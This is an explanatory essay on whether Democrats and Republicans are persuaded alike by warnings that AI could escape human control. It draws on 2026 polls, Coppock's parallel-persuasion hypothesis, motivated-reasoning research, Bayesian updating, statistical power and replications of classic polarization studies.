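# Do Democrats and Republicans respond alike to warnings about AI risk? Parallel persuasion and partisan motivated reasoning

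## The question, and where the two parties stand on AI risk

Some AI researchers and some heads of AI companies warn that advanced systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, or do harm on a comparable scale. An AI catastrophe argument is any argument of this kind. Democrats, Republicans and independents now encounter such arguments in ordinary news coverage. Political scientists have disputed for decades whether people on opposite sides of politics respond alike to the same persuasive material. Most of the evidence comes from older issues such as gun control and capital punishment. AI is a newer and unusual case, for reasons the polls make fairly clear.

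### One page, two readers

Suppose a researcher asks a Democrat and a Republican how concerned they are that AI could escape human control. The possible answers are "not at all", "not very", "somewhat" and "very". Both then read a page arguing that AI could escape human control, and answer the question again. The Democrat goes from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, and the Republican from "not very" to "somewhat". Both have moved one step towards the page's argument, so they disagree by as much as before. If the Republican had stayed at "not very" or dropped to "not at all", their responses to the page would have differed.

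Two people are too few to show anything, and a simple before-and-after comparison is flawed even with two thousand. Some respondents will change their answer because they have now thought about the question twice, or because they saw an alarming headline in between. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing which respondents see the page, while the rest see nothing or read something unrelated. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so any difference in their later answers, beyond chance variation, comes from the page. The average difference between the groups is called the treatment effect. Researchers compute it separately among Democrats and among Republicans to get the effect by party.

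The party gap is a separate quantity, the difference between the two parties' average opinions. Neither quantity determines the other, as some invented figures show. In both tables, the percentages are the share of each group who call themselves very concerned.

A large party gap with equal effects:

| | Did not read the page | Read the page | Effect by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
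| Republicans | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Party gap | 30 points | 30 points | |

No party gap at the start, with unequal effects:

| | Did not read the page | Read the page | Effect by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45% | 55% | +10 points |
| Republicans | 45% | 47% | +2 points |
| Party gap | 0 points | 8 points | |

A poll of only people who had not read the page would show deep partisan division in the first case and perfect agreement in the second. Anyone who used those results to predict persuasion would be wrong in both cases.

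Participants are randomly assigned a page to read but not a party. Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, education and where they get their news, so even a well-measured difference in their responses would not establish that partisanship was the reason.

Surveys also measure differences between the parties less precisely than their overall margins of error suggest. For a survey of 1,165 adults, AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists a margin of sampling error (roughly, how far chance alone might move a result) of 3.7 percentage points for the whole sample, but 5.4 for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. The margin on the gap between the parties is then about 8 points, the square root of 5.4² + 6.0². An experiment on the same sample would have to split each party in half, which doubles the margin on each party's figure: about 11 points for the effect among Democrats, 12 for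 the effect among Republicans, and 16 for the difference between those two effects. The 8-point difference in the second invented table would be well within that last margin. Larger samples help, and so does asking everyone the question beforehand, since researchers can then allow for each person's starting point. But if a study the size of an ordinary poll finds no significant difference between the parties, that is weak evidence that they moved equally.

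### Opinion by party in the second half of 2026

On 24–28 September 2026, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults about the pace of AI and human control. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly.

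The same respondents rated how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important. AP-NORC found similar shares in the two parties on this aim, as well as on protecting workers and promoting innovation. The Associated Press reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that Democrats put more weight than Republicans on limiting environmental harm, while Republicans put more on economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

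In the same poll, the parties differ by 22 points on pace and little or not at all on control. They probably agree on control because an aim like "keep AI under human control" involves no tradeoff when it is listed on its own, and few people would call it unimportant. Slowing down, however, has an obvious drawback for anyone who worries about losing a race with China.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, conducted over six days ending on 5 October, 57% thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). A third of Republicans shared that view of the administration, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. More relevant to the catastrophe argument, the same article reported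 that 62% of voters feared AI could get out of control and endanger the future of humanity.

The wording of a question can widen or shrink the party gap a great deal. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, included the question "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", with safety, innovation and "not sure" as the answers. Between 16 June and 19 July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. It also asked what "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over the next 10 years, with five answers from very positive to very negative. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prints every question in full. In a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, YouGov asked how serious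 the risks of AI are, and published the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports limits on building data centres | 69% | 43% | 26 | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
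| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Supports stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times |
| Prioritises safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

These polls sampled different populations (all adults, registered voters, likely voters), so a difference of a few points between rows means little, and chance could have produced the gaps of 5 and 7 points. The broad pattern is more reliable. Democrats are more worried than Republicans on every question, but majorities of both parties take the worried side on four of the seven. The gap is widest when the question names a concrete restriction or asks about the highest level of alarm.

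In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans, all parties combined, were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

### Why AI is an unusual case

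Many people in both parties already half believe what a warning about AI tells them, whereas a persuasive message on gun control or abortion usually argues for something that one party has favoured for decades and the other has opposed. This existing agreement limits how far an experiment can move opinion. If 8 in 10 people already call human control very important, a page on that subject has little room to raise the share. On the pace of development, 24% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans do not already say that AI is moving too fast, so a warning could well have a larger effect among Republicans simply because more of them are left to persuade.

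Neither party has a position on AI that its voters have had time to absorb. Republicans who look to their party for a view will find at least two. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. But Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has called for federal action on AI, as has Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive who caucuses with the Democrats, according to *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), a Reuters report on an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll.

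Voters seem unsure which party to follow on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust the Democratic Party more on the issue, 21% trust the Republican Party more, and 39% trust neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even among people who identify with a party, only about half consider their own side better equipped to handle AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance and almost none were undecided, but on his handling of AI policy, 40% approved and 42% were not sure.

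Individual opinions are also loosely held. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart, and correlated their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for views on local data centres. Some of that instability comes from careless answers, which occur in every survey, but some is real change, since opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two rounds. General attitudes can also shift quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month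 before. Sampling error could account for part of a shift that size.

The looseness may be partly because few people treat AI as a voting issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The poll was taken before the warnings of September, and the share who rank AI that high may have risen since.

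Democrats and Republicans already disagree about some aspects of AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) described AI in a July report as "not a polarized issue", while noting that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to look after the public's interests. The survey behind that description predates the autumn polls, and gaps of around 20 points on pace and regulation are hard to reconcile with it. The likely voters who were only 7 points apart on safety were 36 points apart on whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy (4% of Democrats, 40% of Republicans). At present, partisan feeling about AI is much more about the president than about whether AI is dangerous. An experiment run now would test the parties before they have fully divided over AI, so equal effects in 2026 would not guarantee equal effects once each party has an established position to defend.

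Two accounts imply different results for such an experiment. The political scientist Alexander Coppock's "persuasion in parallel" hypothesis is that opposed groups respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. If he is right, a page arguing that AI could escape human control should raise concern among both Democrats and Republicans and leave the gap between them roughly unchanged.

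The rival account is partisan motivated reasoning, the idea that two wishes influence how people process political information: a wish to be right and a wish to reach a particular conclusion, often the one that agrees with their party. Where the second wish is strong, partisans who dislike what they read should change their views less than others do, or even move away from the position it argues for, a reaction known as backlash.

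## What each theory predicts, and how the prediction is tested

### Motivated reasoning

The usual starting point for motivated reasoning is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to be right, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Most people who read about politics presumably have both.

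In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, expecting to justify their judgements to others gave people an accuracy goal, so they thought harder and relied less on first impressions. Thinking harder sometimes made their judgements worse, because they gave weight to irrelevant details that a hastier person would have ignored.

In Kunda's account, people with directional goals cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, but their goal biases the search for support. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her past successes more readily than her failures, and perhaps comes up with a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that her search was biased, so she thinks she has been objective. If she can't find enough support, though, she has to accept the unwelcome conclusion, which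 Kunda thought strong arguments often force people to do. Popular versions tend to leave this limit out.

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) describes three ways a directional goal could interfere with how people respond to a political message. They may seek out sources that agree with them, rate evidence as weaker the further it lies from what they already believe (biased evaluation), and think up counterarguments. A Republican who would rather not believe that AI could escape human control might never choose to open a page arguing that it could. A survey experiment puts the page in front of him, so it can't measure the part of motivated reasoning that consists of avoiding such pages.

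A reader who discounts the page completely keeps the view he had, so discounting can reduce the page's effect to zero but can't reverse it. Backlash occurs only if he comes up with counterarguments that he finds more convincing than the page.

### Persuasion in parallel

In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, the book that sets out the hypothesis, Coppock (2021) explains the name with a graph of two lines that have the same slope but different heights. The heights are the average opinions of two groups, which may be far apart, and the slope is the treatment effect. The published book makes the slightly looser claim that partisans on both sides update "roughly in parallel".

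The parallel persuasion hypothesis covers only persuasive information, which Coppock defines as facts and arguments designed to move an attitude in a particular direction. It excludes party cues. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill, for example, can raise support for it among Republican voters and lower it among Democrats. Real messages often contain both, as when a named senator makes an argument. The hypothesis is also about group averages, so many individuals may not change their views or may move in the opposite direction. And it doesn't predict that the parties will agree, since the gap between them stays the same if both move equally.

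Coppock expects something like an opinion article or a video to produce a small movement, about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). About a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

People can dislike a message and still be persuaded by it. Coppock (2019), in an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. She is furious with him and becomes slightly more opposed to the wall, which she now associates with people like him. But she also supports other spending on border security a little more than before, because she took in some of what he told her about it. A researcher who asked only what she thought of his arguments would miss that increase in support.

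Coppock distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, in which there is no backlash. He concedes that the strong form is trivial to refute, since a large enough experiment will find some difference between almost any two groups. The weak form could be true even if one party moved ten times as far as the other. The claim that groups move by "about the same amount" falls between the two and is more interesting, but how close counts as "about the same" is partly a matter of judgement.

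### Equal updating can look unequal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives one meaning to "responding equally". It is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how probable the reader thinks the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable they think it would be if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't bear on the claim, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

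Suppose a page argues that AI will escape human control, and every reader gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.167 | 14.3% | +4.3 points |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 27.3% | +7.3 points |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60.0% | +10.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 | 93.1% | +3.1 points |

If a typical Democrat starts at 20%, a typical Republican starts at 10%, and both give the page a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the Democrat gains 7.3 points and the Republican 4.3, although both found it equally convincing. To gain 7.3 points as well, the Republican would have to find the page more convincing than the Democrat did, giving it a likelihood ratio of about 1.88. When the parties start at different levels, their responses will be parallel in both percentage points and odds only by coincidence.

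The same ambiguity affects real opinion data. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 percentage points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. Relative to its starting level, however, support rose more among Republicans (90%) than among Democrats (70%). Coppock calls it "not at all obvious" which change was bigger.

Bayes' rule also applies only to beliefs that could be true or false, such as the belief that AI will escape human control. It doesn't apply to support for a law that would slow AI down, because that support is not a probability and depends on values as well as facts. The political scientist Andrew Little raised this problem in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a panel discussion of Coppock's book, and nobody on the panel had a solution.

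For beliefs, though, the odds form shows how strongly a directional goal must bias a reader's reasoning to produce backlash. The reader who starts at 10% ends at 14.3% if he accepts the page's full ratio of 1.5, but at 11.8% if he discounts it to 1.2. If he then thinks of counterarguments with a ratio of 0.7, the combined ratio is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 and he ends at 8.5%, which is backlash. Weaker counterarguments, with a ratio of 0.9, would leave him at 10.7%, still slightly persuaded.

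### Motives are hard to see in the results

Little doubts that motivated reasoning implies backlash. He told the panel that directional motives often weaken the effect of information in the mathematical models he had worked on, but that backlash is hard to derive from those models. Diana Mutz, another of the critics, had understood the usual prediction to be no effect, not a reversed one. In the model in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner 2022), voters with different preferences hold different beliefs about a politician, and their beliefs respond less to the politician's performance. *What Motivates Reasoning?* (Groenendyk and Krupnikov 2020) likewise concludes that people with directional motives need not reject information that contradicts their views, and that their response depends partly on what they imagine politics to be. So the scarcity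 of backlash in Coppock's experiments is evidence against the version of the theory that Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought into political science, which predicts backlash, but much weaker evidence against Kunda's.

Little's other point is more awkward for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by experiment. A person who believes something because they want to can respond to new information just like a person who reached the same belief honestly. Suppose two Republicans both put the chance that AI escapes human control at 10%. One has read a good deal and finds the case weak. The other would say 20% on the evidence alone, but he dislikes the idea, and his dislike cuts the odds from 0.25 to 0.111, a factor of 0.44. Both now read the page with a likelihood ratio of 1.5:

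- The honest sceptic goes from odds of 0.111 to 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167, or 14.3%.
- The wishful sceptic goes from odds of 0.25 × 0.44 to 0.25 × 0.44 × 1.5, which is also 0.167, or 14.3%.

The wish to believe something multiplies its odds by the same factor before and after a warning, so it cancels out of the proportional change. Democrats and Republicans could therefore move exactly in parallel even if wishful thinking explained the entire gap between them. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, treat this as one of the main barriers to detecting motivated reasoning.

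The example assumes that the wish affects a reader's overall belief but not how the reader judges each new page. If the wish makes a reader discount the page, the two Republicans will move by different amounts. But they could also move by different amounts because they trust different sources. Druckman and McGrath describe a climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report and accepts an article about the "climate hoax". He may be protecting his belief, or he may want the truth but trust the outlet that published the article and distrust scientists. He ends up with the same opinion either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to persuade him, since a more credible messenger should help if the problem is trust and may not if the problem is motivation.

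In an experiment by Toby Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among more knowledgeable Republicans. Perhaps the more knowledgeable Republicans knew enough to defend a conclusion they wanted, or perhaps they already thought climate scientists were unreliable.

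Ratings of evidence have the same problem. Coppock describes a climate sceptic who thinks that only 5% of studies are good, that a good study would find climate change to be real 1% of the time, and that a bad one would do so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, this sceptic should give a study a 0.05% chance of being good if it concludes that climate change is real, and a 51% chance if it concludes the opposite. Very mistaken starting beliefs can therefore produce extreme biased evaluation without any motive.

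Different responses to AI warnings can be explained in the same two ways. The warnings often come from scientists, whom Democrats and Republicans trust to different degrees, as the Wisconsin report noted. A page that quotes AI researchers could therefore persuade Democrats more than Republicans without anyone reasoning towards a preferred conclusion. But Little shows in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* how people's motives can also shape their beliefs about whether a news source is biased, so a reader may distrust a source because of what it reports.

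Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that an experiment would separate the explanations if it changed people's motives while leaving the information alone. Little and Nunnari did this by varying the order in which people learned things. Under Bayes' rule, that order should not affect people's final beliefs. But if a piece of information creates a motive, it can affect how people interpret what they read next. Little and Nunnari gave participants information about real ballot propositions, randomly assigned them to argue for or against each one, and told them their side either before or after they read the information. Among those who learned their side afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the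 start, the gap was nearly 12 points. Both groups saw the same kind of information and made the same kind of argument, so the extra 5 points probably came from reading with a side to defend. When Little and Nunnari used party endorsements to create the motive instead, the order made no detectable difference.

Thaler's design in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) is more artificial but even cleaner. Participants estimate a figure that has political implications, choosing the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the true figure is higher or lower than their estimate, and judge whether the message comes from a reliable source. Since they consider both directions equally likely, the direction should not affect their judgment of the source's reliability. However, participants trusted the message more when it matched what they wanted to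 believe.

These experiments suggest that people do engage in motivated reasoning about politics, but that it depends on the situation. Someone preparing to argue is probably more prone to it than someone reading a page in a survey. An ordinary AI persuasion experiment is more like the survey, and it can't identify people's motives in any case.

### Party and prior belief are different dividing lines

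The example so far has paired a more worried Democrat with a less worried Republican, but many Republicans are alarmed about AI and many Democrats aren't. Researchers who divide respondents by party are therefore asking a different question from those who divide them by prior belief.

Suppose a message raises concern by 6 points among people who already lean towards thinking AI dangerous and by 2 points among sceptics, whatever their party. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans lean that way, the effect is 4.4 points among Democrats (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2) and 3.6 among Republicans. The effect would differ threefold by prior belief but only by 0.8 points between the parties, and that small gap would come entirely from their different prior beliefs, not from partisanship. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?*, criticise earlier research for measuring people's political identity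 at the expense of their specific beliefs, and for relying on ratings of evidence when the question was whether beliefs had changed. To separate partisanship from prior belief, researchers can ask people about AI before showing the message, then compare Democrats and Republicans who started with similar levels of concern.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, distinguishes two ways people might judge new information. If they judge it by whether it fits their existing beliefs, there is no reason to expect partisan differences on a new issue, because few people have firm beliefs about it yet. If they judge it by whether it fits their political predispositions, partisan differences could appear immediately. In *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, he adds that people who don't change their minds may have heard the arguments before. Someone who has followed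 AI news closely might be unmoved by a warning because it contains nothing new to them.

Even on Kahan's version, readers have to be able to tell which conclusion suits their side. A Republican reading about gun control can tell, but one reading that AI could escape human control may not be able to, given the split between Trump and Bannon. He could work it out if the page included a call for heavy regulation, criticism of Trump or a quote from a prominent Democrat, but a description of the danger alone gives him few clues.

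If people engage in partisan motivated reasoning, Democrats' and Republicans' responses to a warning should differ more on regulation than on whether AI is dangerous. The differences should also be larger among people who follow politics closely, and grow as party leaders commit to positions. Both theories predict that a page about the danger alone, shown in 2026, would have roughly equal effects on the two parties. Finding such effects would fit Coppock's parallel persuasion hypothesis but would be only weak evidence against partisan motivated reasoning.

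### What each account can accommodate

Besides the two main explanations, the table includes a third, in which readers in both parties want the truth but have different prior beliefs or trust different sources.

| Result of the experiment | Persuasion in parallel | Motivated reasoning | Different priors or trust, no directional goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties move equally | Predicted | Compatible, if readers saw no partisan stake, found the argument too strong to dismiss, or let their wishes affect only their starting opinions | Compatible, if both parties found the source about equally credible |
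| Both move the same way, one further | Compatible if the difference is modest; a large difference counts against it | Predicted, if the party that moved less had more reason to resist | Predicted, if the parties trust the source differently or started from different places |
| They move in opposite directions | Refuted, unless the message contained a party cue | Compatible, through counterarguing, but not required | Compatible, if the parties interpret the same evidence differently |

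*Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) supports the bottom right entry. It argues that when unbiased Bayesians in a population disagree and then see the same evidence, we should often expect them to move in opposite directions. People have different background knowledge, which can change which conclusion the evidence supports. A voter who believes that AI companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors might take another dramatic warning from a company head as marketing.

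Coppock argues that any pattern of opinion change can be explained as Bayesian, given a suitable choice of likelihood ratios, or as motivated reasoning, given a suitable mix of goals. Only the persuasion-in-parallel column contains a result that would refute its theory outright. Comparing effects by party is therefore a good way to test whether persuasion happens in parallel, but a poor way to find out why. Druckman similarly objected on the panel that Coppock's experiments can't show that directional reasoning is absent, because Coppock neither measured nor manipulated people's motives.

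### Testing for a difference between the parties

The quantity to test is the effect among Democrats minus the effect among Republicans. Researchers need its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically stray from the truth by chance. The difference between the averages of two separate groups has a standard error of

standard deviation × √(1/size of one group + 1/size of the other)

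Suppose a study has 2,000 respondents, 1,000 from each party, and half of each group reads the page. Concern about AI is measured from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. For the overall effect, the study compares 1,000 readers with 1,000 non-readers, so the standard error is 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 1.12 points. Within one party, it compares 500 with 500, so the standard error is 1.58 points. The difference between the parties' effects combines the error in both, so its standard error is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or about 2.2 points.

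By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

| Quantity | Standard error | Smallest true value the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Effect within one party | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
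| Difference between the parties' effects | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |

A difference of about 6 points between the parties is large for this research, where a typical effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be 2.5 points on this scale. The most lopsided way to get that average without backlash is for Democrats to move 5 points and Republicans not at all. The study would still miss that 5-point difference about four times in ten. If the true difference were 3 points, the study would miss it nearly three times in four, and researchers would need about 8,700 respondents to have an 80% chance of finding it.

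Asking everyone the question beforehand makes the estimates more precise. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer cuts the standard errors by 40%, and the smallest party difference the study can reliably detect falls from 6.3 points to 3.8.

Suppose the study finds that Democrats moved 4 points and Republicans 2. The Democratic effect is significant (4 is more than 1.96 × 1.6) and the Republican effect isn't. To find out whether the parties respond differently, we have to test the difference between the two effects. That difference is 2 points, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −2.4 to 6.4. Republicans might have moved 2 points further than Democrats, or Democrats 6 points further than Republicans, so the study doesn't show that the page works on Democrats and not on Republicans. A report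 of "no significant difference by party" would be accurate, but readers would learn little from it about whether the parties respond alike.

To claim that the effects are equal, or nearly so, researchers need an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they choose a margin, the largest difference between the parties that they would regard as unimportant. They then test whether they can rule out a larger difference in either direction, which they can if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) Unlike an ordinary test, which assumes the parties respond equally and looks for evidence that they don't, an equivalence test assumes they differ by an important amount, so a small, noisy study is unlikely to pass.

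With a margin of 3 points, the study of 2,000 couldn't pass the equivalence test, because its 90% interval extends 3.7 points either side of the estimate. Even if the observed difference were zero, the interval would still include differences of more than 3 points. If the true difference were zero, the study would need about 9,500 respondents for an 80% chance of passing.

"About the same amount" is still vague, because researchers have to choose the margin. At the panel, the political scientist John Sides asked whether persuasion would still count as parallel if one party moved two or three times as far as the other. Coppock has in effect answered yes, at least for a factor of two. In one of his experiments, an article supporting a flat tax moved Republicans 1.13 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.20) and Democrats 0.54 (standard error 0.15). The difference of 0.59 (standard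 error 0.25) is statistically significant. He counts the result as clear evidence for his hypothesis, because both parties moved in the same direction and he regards the difference as mild. A reader with a stricter idea of "parallel" could count it as evidence against. Sides also pointed out that the political effect depends on which party moves further, because movement in the same direction can narrow or widen the gap between the parties.

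A fixed margin can also be too generous. If the average effect is 2.5 points and the margin is 3, the effects would count as equivalent even if one party moved 3.9 points and the other 1.1. A margin of 1 point would be more meaningful, but it would require about 86,000 respondents, or 31,000 if they also answered a question before the warning that correlates at 0.8 with their answer afterwards. Hardly any experiment is that large, so convincing evidence of equal effects has to come from many experiments combined.

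## Laboratory studies that reported opposite movement, and their reruns

The idea that evidence pushes opponents further apart draws heavily on two laboratory studies of American students, from 1979 and 2006. In both, researchers grouped the students by their opinion on an issue, not by party. But if balanced arguments could drive supporters and opponents of gun control apart, a warning about AI might do the same to Democrats and Republicans, so it matters whether the results can be replicated.

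### Capital punishment, 1979

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited college students who supported the death penalty and others who opposed it. Each student read about two fictitious studies, one finding that capital punishment deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. One method compared crime rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. The other compared crime rates before and after 14 states adopted it.

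Supporters of the death penalty thought the research that found a deterrent effect was better designed and more convincing, and opponents thought the same of the research that found none. Lord, Ross and Lepper also asked the students how their views had changed. Supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become less so, although both had read the same mixed evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper attributed this to biased evaluation, and concluded that social science would often "fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

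Coppock criticises the study for its lack of random assignment and for how it measured opinion change. Every student read one piece of research on each side, so there was no comparison group that read different evidence. If the students' views did harden, the evidence may have been the cause, but so may thinking hard about capital punishment and remembering why they held those views.

The measure, self-reported change, may be the more serious problem. To say accurately how much her view has changed, a student has to remember what she thought before and compare it with what she thinks now. It is much easier to report which side she is on. Suppose her support for the death penalty falls from 85 to 82 on a 100-point scale. She still supports it and has just found fault with a study that questioned it, so she may well say she is more in favour than before. If opponents make the same mistake in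 the other direction, the two sides will appear to move apart when their attitudes have moved closer together.

The choice of measure seems to matter. Velez and Liu (2024) recount in *Confronting Core Issues* that Miller and colleagues in 1993, and Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao in 1996, measured people's actual attitudes and failed to reproduce the polarization.

### The same materials with random assignment

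Kuhn and Lao shared the original materials with Andrew Guess and Coppock, who used them to run a stronger version of the experiment. They first surveyed 1,659 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay (Guess and Coppock 2018, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*). Respondents rated their attitude to capital punishment and their belief about whether it reduces crime, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Only those whose answers were clearly on the same side (both 5 to 7, or both 1 to 3) could go on to the main experiment. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives a corrected count of 686 participants, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents.

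Each participant read two research reports whose conclusions were randomly assigned. A report could find that capital punishment reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that the data show no clear pattern, which makes six possible pairs. The pair with one report on each side resembles what the students read in 1979. Participants answered the same two questions before and after reading, so they didn't have to estimate how much their views had changed.

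The table gives the estimated difference between reading two reports that capital punishment increases crime and two reports that it reduces crime.

| Measure (1 to 7) | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that capital punishment reduces crime | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Support for capital punishment | +0.68 | +0.23 |

The two sides moved almost exactly in parallel on the factual question. On the policy, both moved in the same direction, but supporters moved three times as far, a statistically significant difference. Sides asked Coppock whether that still counts as parallel.

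Part of the reason could be that opponents' support was already near the bottom of the scale. Those who read one report on each side averaged 1.76 out of 7, which would explain why further evidence against capital punishment hardly moved them. It would not explain why each report in favour raised their support by only 0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps many of them oppose executions on moral grounds, in which case they could accept that the death penalty deters crime without wanting it. Similarly, someone might come to think that losing control of AI is more likely and still not want the government to regulate it, so an experiment that measures only perceived risk or only support for regulation could give a misleading picture of the other.

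The redesign also allows a more direct test of the 1979 claim. If mixed evidence polarizes people, supporters who read one report on each side should end up more favourable to capital punishment than supporters who read two inconclusive reports, and opponents should end up less favourable. Both groups were slightly more favourable after the mixed pair, by 0.19 points among supporters (standard error 0.16) and 0.06 among opponents (standard error 0.10), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The mixed pair also raised belief that capital punishment reduces crime by about 0.3 points in both groups. This increase was statistically significant among opponents, whose belief should have fallen if mixed evidence polarizes people.

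This comparison isn't perfect, because Guess and Coppock followed the original study and included no group that read nothing. The averages could also hide backlash in some individuals, but Guess and Coppock checked whether answers became more spread out, as polarization would cause, and found no convincing sign that they did. When they contacted people again at least ten days later, the effects had shrunk but were still in the direction of the evidence. They also found no backlash in the same article's experiments on gun control and the minimum wage.

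### Gun control and affirmative action, 2006

Taber and Lodge suspected that the reruns of the 1990s had failed because the material was too dull to make anyone want to defend a position. For their own experiments, they recruited students at Stony Brook University in New York and used impassioned arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real interest groups.

In one experiment, students rated four arguments for gun control and four against. They gave higher ratings to the arguments they already agreed with, which Taber and Lodge called the prior attitude effect and which amounts to biased evaluation. They also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with, and when invited to write down their thoughts, they put more effort into attacking those arguments than into supporting the ones they liked. Taber and Lodge called this disconfirmation bias. (Other students did the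 same exercise with affirmative action.)

The evidence for polarization came from a different experiment, in which students chose arguments to read from a board. The arguments came from the Republican Party, the National Rifle Association, the Democratic Party and a group called Citizens Against Handguns, and students tended to pick sources on their own side. Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after, and found that students who started further from neutral had moved even further from it. The researchers took this to mean that balanced information had made both sides more extreme.

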